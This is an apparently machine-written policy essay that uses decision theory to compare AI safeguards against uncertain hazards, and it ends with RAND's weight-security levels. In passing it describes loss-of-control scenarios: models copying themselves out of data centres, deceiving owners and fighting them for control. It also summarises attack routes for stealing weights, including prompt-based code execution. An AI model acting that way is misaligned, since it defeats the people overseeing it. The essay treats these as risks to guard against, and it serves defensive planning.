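# No-regret AI safeguards: which protections pay off whichever dangerous capability emerges

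## What a no-regret safeguard is, and why some must be chosen before the hazard is known

A no-regret safeguard is a protection that leaves its buyer no worse off than doing nothing, whichever dangerous abilities AI models turn out to have, and even if they have none. Developers and governments want such safeguards because they often have to pay for protection before they know which dangers a model will pose. A company may need to secure its computers, hire staff and write monitoring software long before it trains the model those precautions are for. At that stage, nobody knows if the model will be able to help someone design a virus or break into a power grid.

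Some safeguards depend less than others on knowing which hazard will arise. A hazard is a kind of serious harm that an AI capability could enable. A general safeguard reduces harm from several hazards, while a hazard-specific safeguard reduces harm from only one, so the money spent on it may be wasted if that hazard never arises. A low-regret safeguard, a looser category, has a small net cost if no hazard arises and a large benefit if one does.

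### What developers have promised

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and can train away its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Customers who use the model through the developer's own service are easier to police, because the developer can run a misuse classifier, a program that monitors the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags or blocks dangerous use.

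Many leading developers have written down when they will strengthen these protections. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and promise to have a given safeguard in place if a model reaches each threshold. Such a promise is usually called an if-then commitment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' policies. Nine had capability thresholds, eleven promised to protect the weights, and all twelve promised some safeguard on the model as customers use it.

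The companies tracked much the same hazards. Eleven of the twelve tracked biological or chemical weapons, often with radiological and nuclear ones (together called CBRN). Ten tracked cyberattacks, and an eleventh, Cohere, listed malware. Six tracked automated AI research, in which models take over much of the work of building better models. Fewer listed loss of control, where a system acts outside its developer's control, and they used different terms for it. Naver and xAI used "loss of control", Google DeepMind wrote of misalignment, and Magic wrote of models that replicate on their own.

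Automated research belongs on the list of dangerous capabilities with weapons and attacks, even though faster research hurts nobody directly. METR's policy director, Painter (2025), explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that once AI agents do the research, the pace of progress becomes hard to bound, and a developer can no longer say with confidence what its systems cannot do. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt reassurances about every other hazard on the list, and so to want protections that do not depend on knowing which hazard comes next.

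### When waiting for a test result fails

Painter argued that people who think dangerous capabilities are far away, or nonsense, should not object to if-then commitments, because if those people are right, no test will ever trigger a commitment and nobody will have to do anything.

That is true only if the developer can build the safeguard after the test result comes in. Suppose a company needs eighteen months to make its systems secure enough to keep criminal hackers from stealing the weights. A test today shows that its newest model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and hackers could steal the model and start using it within six months. The company then goes eighteen months without the protection it promised, and for the last twelve of them hackers could already be doing harm with the model. These figures are invented, but the same comparison applies to any safeguard.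 Lead time is the time from deciding to build a safeguard to having it work. Warning time is the time from the first clear sign of a dangerous capability to the first serious harm it could do. When lead time is longer than warning time, the developer has to start before the sign appears, by at least the difference, so a sceptic has to spend money on the safeguard even if the sceptic turns out to be right.

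Security measures can take a long time to put in place and disrupt other work. Painter recounted that someone from a company of about 30 people thought meeting the proposed security requirements might require the entire team to stop all other work and focus on security.

Stopping when a model proves dangerous protects against some hazards better than others. Eight of the policies in METR's comparison include conditions for halting development, and nine include conditions for halting deployment. Halting deployment works against customers who would misuse the model. It does much less to prevent theft, because a model that has failed a safety test already exists and can be stolen. It also does little if the model itself is the danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that training a misaligned model and using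 it in-house could be enough to lose control of it.

The warning may also never come. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an outdated OpenAI model, which at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a standard security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Developers hope to see weaker, precursor abilities before the dangerous ones, but the two can arrive together, leaving no warning time. Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about loss of control. They think thorough enough testing could in principle catch misuse dangers in a finished model before release, though they do not think current testing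 is that thorough.

A model's specific abilities are also hard to predict from its training run. As developers add data and computing power, the model's average error falls along a fairly smooth curve, but specific abilities can seem to appear suddenly, according to Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They warn that by the time regulators understand what a system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good early, when the government knows least.

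Governments also need time to prepare. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, rated 13 kinds of government response against a range of imagined AI crises. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a state could not deploy the response in time unless it had prepared beforehand. The ratings were somewhat better for biological and cyber crises, because existing agencies could take on part of the work. These are the researchers' own judgements, with at most two ratings for each response, and they treat them as tentative. Still, the results count against waiting to see which crisis emerges before preparing.

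### Two older versions of the idea

Climate policymakers faced the same difficulty a generation earlier. In 1990 a working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had to set out options without knowing how much warming to expect, how well any countermeasure would work or what it would cost. The first criterion in its *Policymakers Summary of the Response Strategies Working Group* was that measures be "beneficial for reasons other than climate change and justifiable in their own right". Energy efficiency was one example, since it saves fuel however much the climate warms. Another was cutting emissions of CFCs, industrial gases that trap heat and also destroy the ozone layer.

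Such measures became known as "no regrets". BuildingGreen, a publisher on environmentally sound construction, quoted a definition under which their benefits to society must at least equal their costs, excluding any benefit from slowing climate change. This rule suited people who doubted global warming. The Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, recommended a no-regrets strategy instead of President Clinton's target for carbon dioxide emissions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, published by another advocacy group, proposed removing government interventions that held back cleaner technology, a reform worth having "whether or not climate change is a serious threat".

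These groups thought policy should stop at the no-regrets list. By the time BuildingGreen ran its definition, the IPCC was arguing that the evidence justified going further. Lempert and Hammitt (1993) took a position in between in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*. They wanted governments to put research, institutional reform and technical aid to poorer countries ahead of binding emission targets, because delay could close off later choices. Research into cleaner technology fails the strict no-regrets rule, since it might never repay its cost in a world that did not warm, but it makes it possible to act quickly later.

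Emergency planners assumed that some disaster would strike and asked how much of the response would be the same whichever one it was. An early statement of this approach is the National Governors' Association's *Comprehensive emergency management* (1979), a handbook for American governors. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then built its advice to states and towns around the needs that all hazards share, first in the *Guide for the Development of State and Local Emergency Operations Plans* (1990) and then in its replacement, the *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996). FEMA asked each community to write one plan instead of a separate one for each hazard. The core of the plan covers eight functions, including warning, evacuation, communications and medical care, and appendices add details specific to earthquakes, hurricanes or chemical spills.

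Part of FEMA's reasoning was that any list of hazards may leave something out. Its own list was incomplete in 1996, when the attachment on terrorism was only a heading followed by the words "to be developed". The agency later overcorrected by making terrorism the subject of 12 of its 15 national planning scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues observe that this skewed the list of capabilities that planners derived from the scenarios.

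### Ready for flu

Britain's preparations before COVID-19 show how easily a plan for one scenario can be mistaken for a general one. The only UK-wide pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the Department of Health had written it for influenza. Officials believed it would also work for other respiratory diseases, describing the country as "ready for flu, ready for anything". A year before the pandemic, a government review praised the country's "world-leading capabilities", according to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. When COVID-19 came, the government all but abandoned the strategy. Hallett (2024), who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

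Preparing for the wrong virus was only part of the failure. The planners assumed that nobody could contain a new virus, so they prepared to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks and gave little thought to preventing them. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this doctrine was a significantly bigger error than planning for influenza. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy since 2018 and had good reason to blame his predecessors, but Hallett also lists the neglect of prevention among the strategy's main flaws. Mengesha and colleagues offer another explanation, that the planners failed to anticipate infection without symptoms, but this fits the record less well. Hallett's table of past outbreaks shows that symptomless infection was widespread in all five influenza pandemics from 1918 to 2009, so a careful plan for flu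 should have allowed for it.

Britain already had some of what it needed. NHS England ran a separate programme for rare and deadly infections, which routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them. Nobody had connected that programme to the pandemic strategy or made it possible to expand, and neither covered COVID-19. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, told the inquiry that no country can keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that "there are generic capabilities which are important across the piece". Contact tracing at scale is one such capability, and the 2011 strategy did not provide it, although its writers believed the plan was adaptable.

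### Two questions that are easy to confuse

An AI safeguard can be judged by two separate tests. The first, which comes from emergency planning, is whether it helps against many AI hazards. The second, which comes from climate economics, is whether it is worthwhile even if no AI hazard appears.

People often ask whether a safeguard would help across different hazards, but assume it would also be worth having if none emerged. Mengesha and colleagues, for instance, define a no-regret capability as one that is useful in every future and never backfires. But the futures in their exercise are all crises, of four kinds: concentration of power, loss of control, biological attack and cyberattack. A government capability could rank first in that exercise even if nobody had considered its value in a decade without a crisis.

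Four safeguards show how the answers can differ. Weight security protects a model's weights from theft. A pathogen filter is a misuse classifier for dangerous questions about biology. In DNA-order screening, companies that sell made-to-order DNA check their orders and customers. An incident desk has staff who take reports of AI failures and misuse and pass them to people who can act.

| Safeguard | Does it serve many AI hazards? | Does it pay if no AI hazard appears? |
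|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Yes; a thief gets all the model's abilities at once | At ordinary commercial levels, probably; against state spies, probably not |
| Pathogen filter | No, biology only | No; it costs computing power and can block legitimate research |
| DNA-order screening | No, biology only | Probably; it also hinders attackers who use no AI |
| Incident desk | Yes | Perhaps, if it is cheap and also handles everyday faults |

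A no-regret safeguard need not be general. DNA-order screening guards against a single hazard, but that hazard existed before AI and would remain without it. Weight security protects against many hazards, but its upper tiers may not be no-regret. The lower tiers roughly match standard commercial practice, as Painter notes, and a company has trade secrets to protect in any case. The upper tiers aim to keep out foreign governments, and specialists disagree about how far that is possible. If none of the hazards appeared, the buyer could be left with a very large bill.

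Whether a safeguard counts as no-regret also depends on whose costs and benefits are included. The climate definition was based on costs and benefits to society as a whole. A company that sells DNA pays for screening, but the public gets most of the safety, so a screening requirement could be no-regret for society and still lose the company money on every order.

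## How to test whether a safeguard is worth buying early

A buyer who does not know which hazard will appear can still compare safeguards by listing the possible futures, working out what each safeguard would cost in each one, and looking at how badly each purchase could turn out.

Suppose a biological hazard, a cyber hazard, both or neither might appear. Each would cause 100 units of damage without a safeguard. The buyer can afford only one safeguard, and every safeguard costs 10 units. A general safeguard cuts the damage from each hazard by 40%. A hazard-specific safeguard cuts the damage from one hazard by 80% and doesn't affect the other. The total cost in each future is the price of the safeguard plus the remaining damage.

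| Purchase | Neither hazard | Biological only | Cyber only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| General safeguard | 10 | 70 | 70 | 130 |
| Biological safeguard | 10 | 30 | 110 | 130 |
| Cyber safeguard | 10 | 110 | 30 | 130 |

For instance, if only the biological hazard appears, the buyer of the general safeguard pays 10 for it and suffers 60 in damage, for a total of 70.

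The buyer then finds the lowest cost in each column and subtracts it from the column's other entries. The difference is the buyer's regret, which is how much better the buyer could have done in the future that came about.

| Purchase | Neither hazard | Biological only | Cyber only | Both | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| General safeguard | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
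| Biological safeguard | 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Cyber safeguard | 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Under minimax regret, a rule from decision theory, the buyer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. That is the general safeguard, at 40, followed by doing nothing at 70 and the two hazard-specific safeguards at 80 each. By this measure, guessing the wrong hazard is worse than buying nothing. For example, someone who buys the biological safeguard and then meets only the cyber hazard faces a cost of 110, when the cyber safeguard would have kept it to 30, so the regret is 80.

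The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951 while reviewing a book by Abraham Wald, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Wald had studied the maximin rule, which compares options only by their worst results, and Savage thought it too pessimistic. In this example, each of the three safeguards leaves the buyer with a cost of 130 if both hazards appear, so maximin ranks them equally. Regret distinguishes them because it leaves out the damage that no available purchase could have prevented.

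### Closing the gap to no-regret

The general safeguard is the best choice under Savage's rule, but it is not no-regret. If neither hazard appears, its buyer is 10 worse off than someone who did nothing. To become no-regret, it needs a side benefit worth at least 10, such as protecting trade secrets or catching everyday faults. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012), a World Bank paper on climate risk, gives the example of repairing leaky water pipes, which is almost always a good investment however the climate changes.

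With a side benefit that large, the buyer can rule out doing nothing without estimating any probabilities. Doing nothing is a dominated option because the safeguard is at least as good in every future and better in some. Dominitz and Manski report that researchers nearly all agree on ruling out dominated options, but agree much less on how to choose among the rest.

The term "no-regret" can mislead because it compares a safeguard only with doing nothing. Even if the general safeguard brings a side benefit of 10, its buyer has a regret of 30 if only the biological hazard appears, because the biological safeguard would have been the better purchase.

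The example also depends on a tight budget. With 20 to spend, the buyer could get both hazard-specific safeguards, at a total cost of 20 if neither hazard appears, 40 if one does and 60 if both do. The largest regret for the pair would be 20. The largest regret for the general safeguard alone would rise to 70, because the pair would do much better if both hazards appeared. So a general safeguard is not always the better choice, even when nobody knows which hazard is coming. Buying a strong safeguard against each hazard may be better if the list of hazards is short and complete and the buyer can afford them all. But those safeguards fail against a hazard that nobody listed. If a third hazard of the same size appeared alone, the total cost would be 120 with the pair and 70 with the general safeguard, provided the general safeguard also worked against that hazard.

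Which futures the buyer considers matters as much as the budget. Dominitz and Manski stress that changing the list of possible futures can markedly change the preferred action, even when the options, values and decision rule stay the same. If the buyer in the example had listed only the biological hazard, the biological safeguard would have been the clear choice, with a largest regret of 10. Britain's pandemic planners used a similarly narrow list when they prepared for influenza.

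### When some hazards are likelier than others

The main objection to minimax regret is that it doesn't account for how likely each future is. Suppose the biological hazard has a 50% chance of appearing and the cyber hazard has a 0.1% chance. The regret table stays the same, so the rule still favours the general safeguard. But the average cost of buying it would be about 40, compared with about 20 for the biological safeguard, so few people would choose it on those odds.

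A buyer with usable probabilities can instead compare how much damage each safeguard would prevent on average. If the two cost the same, the general safeguard is the better purchase when

g × Σ(pᵢLᵢ) > s × pⱼLⱼ

For each hazard i, pᵢ is the probability that it appears and Lᵢ is the damage it would do without a safeguard. Σ means the sum over all hazards. The general safeguard cuts the damage from every hazard by the fraction g, and the specific safeguard cuts the damage from hazard j alone by the fraction s. If the prices differ, the buyer subtracts each safeguard's price from the damage it is expected to prevent before comparing the two.

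When there are n hazards, all equally likely and equally damaging, the comparison shrinks to

n × g > s

In the example, n is 2, g is 0.4 and s is 0.8, so the two sides are equal. A third hazard of the same kind would raise the left side to 1.2 and make the general safeguard the better choice. With only two hazards, if the biological one is even slightly more likely than the cyber one, the biological safeguard prevents more damage on average. The buyer therefore only needs to judge which hazard is more likely, and does not need exact probabilities.

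Deciding whether to buy either safeguard takes more information. At a price of 10, the general safeguard has to prevent at least 10 of damage on average. With two equally likely hazards, it meets that threshold if each has at least a 12.5% chance of appearing. If the safeguard also has a side benefit that saves 6 whether or not a hazard appears, a 5% chance of each is enough. If the side benefit saves 10, the buyer breaks even with no hazards at all. Low-regret safeguards have side benefits that cover most of their price, so even a sceptic's probabilities are high enough to justify buying them.

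The formula oversimplifies by giving the general safeguard the same effect on every hazard. Good weight security, for example, does a lot to stop thieves but nothing to stop a paying customer from misusing the model. A careful buyer would estimate a separate g for each hazard, and some of those values might be close to zero.

Probabilities and damages are hard to estimate even for hazards with a long record. Hallegatte and colleagues assessed a project to protect New Orleans against the strongest class of hurricane, at a construction cost of about $20 billion. They first estimated the benefits at $1.3 billion or $6 billion, depending on how heavily they discounted the future, so the project looked like a clear waste of money. They then varied the assumptions within reasonable limits, including the effect of climate change on storms, the full cost of a flood and the weight given to losses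 among poorer people. The benefits ranged from $0.6 billion to $140 billion, so analysts using the same method could reject the project or find it worth seven times its cost.

Forecasts about AI have no such record, and Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Expected value may also be no less sensitive to remote possibilities than minimax regret. If one hazard could do almost unlimited damage, it outweighs all the others in the sum even if its probability is tiny. Hallegatte and colleagues cite the economist Martin Weitzman's work on this problem in climate policy, where allowing for a small chance of enormous damage can imply that the world should stop all greenhouse gas emissions at once.

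### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for planning under deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, how the system works or the value of the outcomes. Analysts start with several plans, run each one through many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the plans and repeat the exercise. This reverses the usual order, in which analysts predict the future and then design a plan for it.

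Hallegatte and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary government that wants to control floods and provide irrigation in a forested valley. Plan X is one medium-sized dam. Plan Y has two smaller dams and a little forest management, and plan Z has one small dam, local ponds and a lot of forest management. The analysts score the plans with plus and minus signs in four futures that combine different levels of rainfall and timber demand. Plan X does best if conditions stay the same, but heavier rain would bring dangerous erosion and flooding.

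If each plus counts as one point, the two rules for avoiding bad outcomes select different plans. Maximin selects plan Z, which never scores below two. Minimax regret selects plan Y, which is never more than one point short of the best plan. Even if nobody settles that disagreement, the exercise has shown that heavy rain is the main weakness of plan X. The designers can respond with a new plan, such as a small dam they can enlarge later.

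Computers allow the same approach on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) drew 100 versions of a climate and economic model from published research. It worked out the best policy under each version, then tested those policies across a range of futures to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong led to faster emissions cuts. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends something similar for AI policy: generating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing at length for the one to three that seem most likely.

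In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Mengesha (2026) writes that AI developers' safety policies set conditions for each company's decisions about its own models but include little about how companies and governments would work together if those controls failed. Mengesha argues that planning based on shared assumptions goes wrong either because the parties never agree on the assumptions or because they agree on ones that turn out to be false.

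Critics say that robust methods are pessimistic and that unlikely disasters can drive the decision. Hallegatte and colleagues reply that the pessimism comes from the situation, because any sensible choice may depend on the worst cases when nobody understands them well. They propose involving the people affected in deciding which futures to plan for and which risks to accept. This is reasonable, but it still involves probabilities, because leaving a far-fetched future off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Others can challenge that forecast only if the planners write down what they left out and why.

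### Paying now for the slow parts

All the calculations so far treat a safeguard as bought whole or not at all. Many safeguards include parts that take years, such as a secure building or a trained team, and parts that a company can add in weeks. A buyer whose lead time is longer than the warning time has to start before the warning, but may be able to add the quick parts later.

Let k be the cost of building the slow parts now and K the cost of finishing the job after a warning. The finished safeguard would prevent damage of A, and p is the probability that the hazard appears. The buyer pays k in every future. If the hazard appears, the buyer pays K as well and avoids A. The partial build is therefore better than doing nothing when

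k < p(A − K)

Suppose p is 0.1, A is 60, k is 2 and K is 8. The right side comes to 5.2, so a partial build costing 2 gains 3.2 on average. Building the whole safeguard now would cost 10 and prevent 6 of damage on average, a loss of 4. The partial build does better because the buyer pays the finishing cost of 8 only if the hazard appears, which has a 10% chance. A partial build is worth having if that chance is at least 4%, while a full build needs a chance of almost 17%. If the chance is between those two figures, the buyer should start the safeguard now but finish it only if the hazard appears.

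These results assume a clear warning that leaves enough time to finish the safeguard. If the warning comes in time in only half the cases where the hazard appears, the average gain from the partial build drops from 3.2 to 0.6. Below about 38%, the buyer would do better to spend nothing. When the hazard is more likely, unreliable warnings can make it worth building everything at once. If p is 0.3 and the warning comes in time in half the cases, the full build gains 8 on average and the partial build gains 5.8. False alarms also cost money, because the buyer pays to finish a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary.

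Warnings may be more reliable for some AI hazards than for others. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can reveal the potential for misuse better than the potential for loss of control, a developer can more safely leave a safeguard against misuse partly built than one against loss of control.

Economists call this kind of purchase a real option because, like a financial option, it gives the buyer the right but not the obligation to go ahead later. Devpolicy's *Getting real about adaptation to climate change* describes a government that prepares the land for a sea wall now and builds the wall only if the sea rises enough to require it. If the wall proves unnecessary, the government can sell the land or use it for something else, which reduces the net cost of the option. Hallegatte and colleagues warn that the approach suits only problems where time brings better information.

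Delay can also make the remaining work more expensive. Water managers in Copenhagen design new drains for 70% more runoff than the city has now, to allow for population growth and the possibility that climate change will bring heavier rain. They don't know how much extra capacity the city will need, but a larger drain costs little more at the design stage, and enlarging one later is difficult and expensive. Similarly, a company that builds a monitoring system with room for new classifiers may spend only slightly more at the start and avoid rebuilding the system later.

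*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) applies the argument to governments. It argues that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI would probably take years to build, so governments should acquire expertise, legal powers and sources of information now and put off most restrictions until the need is clearer. In the formula's terms, the institutions are slower to put in place than the restrictions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, looks for policies that have some benefit even if the risks prove unlikely. It takes a similar approach to the security of model weights, recommending that the government prototype stronger protections in its own facility.

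Another way to keep costs low in a future without the hazard is to charge for harm only after it occurs. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, proposes this for the danger that an AI system rapidly improves itself and escapes its owners' control. Hanson doubts that such an event is near but wants a policy that would suit people who disagree. The owner of a system that caused harm would owe damages of

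D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm done, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose. N is how many of eight danger signs contributed to the harm, among them intentional deception, self-improvement and fighting the owners for control. If M is 10 and F is 2, a system that did 90 of harm while showing three of the signs would cost its owner (90 + 10) × 2³ = 800. The formula is meant to punish near misses severely enough that owners also guard against catastrophe.

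An owner whose system never did any harm would pay no damages but might still pay insurance premiums, because Hanson would require liability insurance where damages could exceed the owner's wealth. These premiums would be due whether or not the system ever caused harm, so the proposal is low-regret at best. The size of the regret depends on what insurers would charge for a risk they have never had to price.

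### Measuring how broadly a measure helps

To use any of these formulas, a buyer needs to know how many hazards a measure helps against and how much it helps. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate this for governments. They define a capability as an action a government can take on a particular target, such as cutting off access to an AI system that customers are already using. They collected crisis scenarios from published sources, deliberately choosing ones that differ in, for instance, whether someone intended the harm and whether one group or many had access to the dangerous capability.

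A capability counts as no-regret in a given scenario if it passes three checks. The scenario must create a need for it. It must have at least a partial effect on the crisis, which is the middle grade on a three-point scale. Its side effects, also graded on a three-point scale, must be no worse than the middle grade. The researchers rank capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they pass all three checks.

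The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, so the ranking is a demonstration of the method. The two leading capabilities were both forms of coordination, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. They stayed at or near the top under most of the other decision rules tested. The researchers draw two fairly cheap recommendations from this. Governments should decide in advance which institution would lead the response to each type of crisis, and check whether they have working relationships with the AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators they would need.

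The order changed when the researchers counted only decisive measures, those that would alter the course of a crisis. Cutting off deployed AI systems then ranked first, at 32% of scenarios. It was useful in fewer scenarios than mobilising institutions, but could settle the outcome in many of them. Mobilising institutions helped in nearly every scenario but was decisive in just 4%.

The formula n × g > s helps explain the reversal. Counting the scenarios in which a measure helps gives an estimate of n, the number of hazards it covers. It gives little information about g, the size of the effect, because partial help counts as much as a complete solution. The count also treats every scenario as equally likely and equally harmful. The researchers acknowledge that this is itself a choice, since whoever picks the scenarios also decides how much weight each type of crisis gets.

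The score does not include the price of a capability. The mildest grade for side effects covers measures whose only costs are money and effort, so a capability that needed billions a year to maintain could score as well as a list of telephone numbers. The exercise also includes no future without a crisis. For both reasons, the score measures how general a capability is, and a government would need a separate cost estimate before calling anything no-regret in the economic sense.

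The formulas above value each safeguard on its own, but another of the pilot's results raises a problem with this. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the researchers judged as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so a government lacking any one of them would fail. Biological scenarios required far fewer. The ratings also assumed that the steps after each one would succeed, so an agency that can detect a runaway AI system gets full credit for detection even if nobody has the power to shut the system down. A government with half of the necessary capabilities might have much less than half of the protection, or in the worst case none.

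Surveys of outside experts can draw on more people than a small research team, but they often cover different questions. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts about 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The experts were doubtful about most of the measures, and their doubts about feasibility grew with each round. They were most hopeful about voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks, and least hopeful about mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what.

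These rankings reflect political prospects as well as usefulness. The experts judged how feasible and desirable each measure was, and they thought the federal government was unlikely to pass comprehensive rules within five to ten years. They answered in January and February 2025, before incident-reporting duties in California and the European Union took effect. The main findings concern catastrophic harm as a whole, so they cannot show whether a measure would work equally well against biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

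In a much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe various risks were, who was vulnerable to them and who was responsible for dealing with them. They did not ask how well any safeguard would work or what it would cost, and they recommend a separate study on effectiveness and practicality. Answers like these could help estimate L, the damage from each hazard, but not g or s.

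### Opportunity costs and measures that look free

Money and staff that go to one safeguard are not available for another, so strictly speaking no safeguard is free. The cost in the table should therefore include the value of what those resources could otherwise have done. If the engineers who would build the general safeguard are paid 10 but could otherwise do work worth 15, the safeguard costs 15 and needs a side benefit of at least 15 to be no-regret.

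A government with a few dozen specialists cannot do everything at once, so it needs a test that helps it decide what those people should do first. Winter and Bullock pay too little attention to this. They argue that if governments take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, almost anything that even slightly improves the chances of a good outcome is worth its cost. Given how much is at stake, they may be right about each measure taken alone, but nearly every measure would pass that test, so it does not help a government choose among them.

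A second objection is that if a measure really paid for itself, somebody would already have adopted it. This is partly true, but leaky pipes are common even though repairing them usually pays. Winter and Bullock argue that AI companies might pass over worthwhile protections because competition pushes them to move quickly and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Even if a measure is no-regret for society, a company that would lose money on it will probably not act without a subsidy or a legal duty.

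Sometimes nobody is responsible for connecting the parts of a safeguard, as with Britain's contact tracing for rare infections. This kind of problem may be cheap to fix once someone is responsible for it.

In other cases, the people who rejected the measure knew about a drawback that its supporters had missed. Before a regulator calls a neglected safeguard no-regret, it should ask the companies why they have not adopted it. Some will exaggerate the burden, but their answers can still reveal problems that do not appear in a budget. For the small company that Painter described, the disruption to other work may have mattered more than the price of the security equipment.

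## Securing model weights

Most safeguards around an AI model work only while it runs on the developer's computers. A thief who copies the weights escapes the misuse classifiers, account bans and logs, and can train away the model's refusals. Nobody can recall the stolen copy.

Stealing a model is much cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently.

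Keeping thieves out therefore guards against misuse in every field. It may also help against loss of control, because a model that tried to copy itself out of a data centre would meet many of the same barriers as a human spy. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which is preparing the highest level of protection for AI weights. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart argued that no barrier could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong containment could allow time to find something better.

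The value of weight security also depends on how well the developer prevents misuse of its public service. Someone who can get dangerous help from that service with a few clever prompts doesn't need to steal the weights. If the developer prevents this, theft becomes more attractive and weight security prevents more harm.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors, or methods an attacker could use to get closer to the weights. Many are familiar to any company, such as exploiting outdated software, guessing passwords or tricking employees into revealing them. Others are spying methods, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting an agent hired, tampering with equipment before delivery or picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off. Five are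 specific to AI, including prompts that cause a system to run the attacker's code. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems.

The experts scored how feasible each attack method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminals and other non-state attackers but feasible for states, so a company worried only about criminals can ignore them. Some of the other methods are cheaper than many security specialists realise. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

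Strong protection against one method of theft does not make up for weak protection against another. A company could guard its main copy of the weights well and still lose them because someone left a second copy on a less secure machine.

### Five security levels

RAND then defined a security level for each class of attacker. Every level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Typical measures added |
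|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
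| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, specialised hardware for outside connections, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, eight independent layers |

RAND is more cautious about SL5, the top level, than about the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

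RAND describes some measures as critical. At SL2, a company should gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this. At SL3, it should give fewer people access and make everyone else work through restricted software. Several experts wanted access limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also judged confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, to be feasible in the near term, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

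The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, a company doesn't need the extra protection of SL4 or SL5, and if the second is right, that protection won't stop the attackers it is meant for. Paying for these levels is therefore worthwhile only if both groups are wrong.

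### Where the leading companies stand

Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 in December 2026 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Companies at that level should be able to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government.

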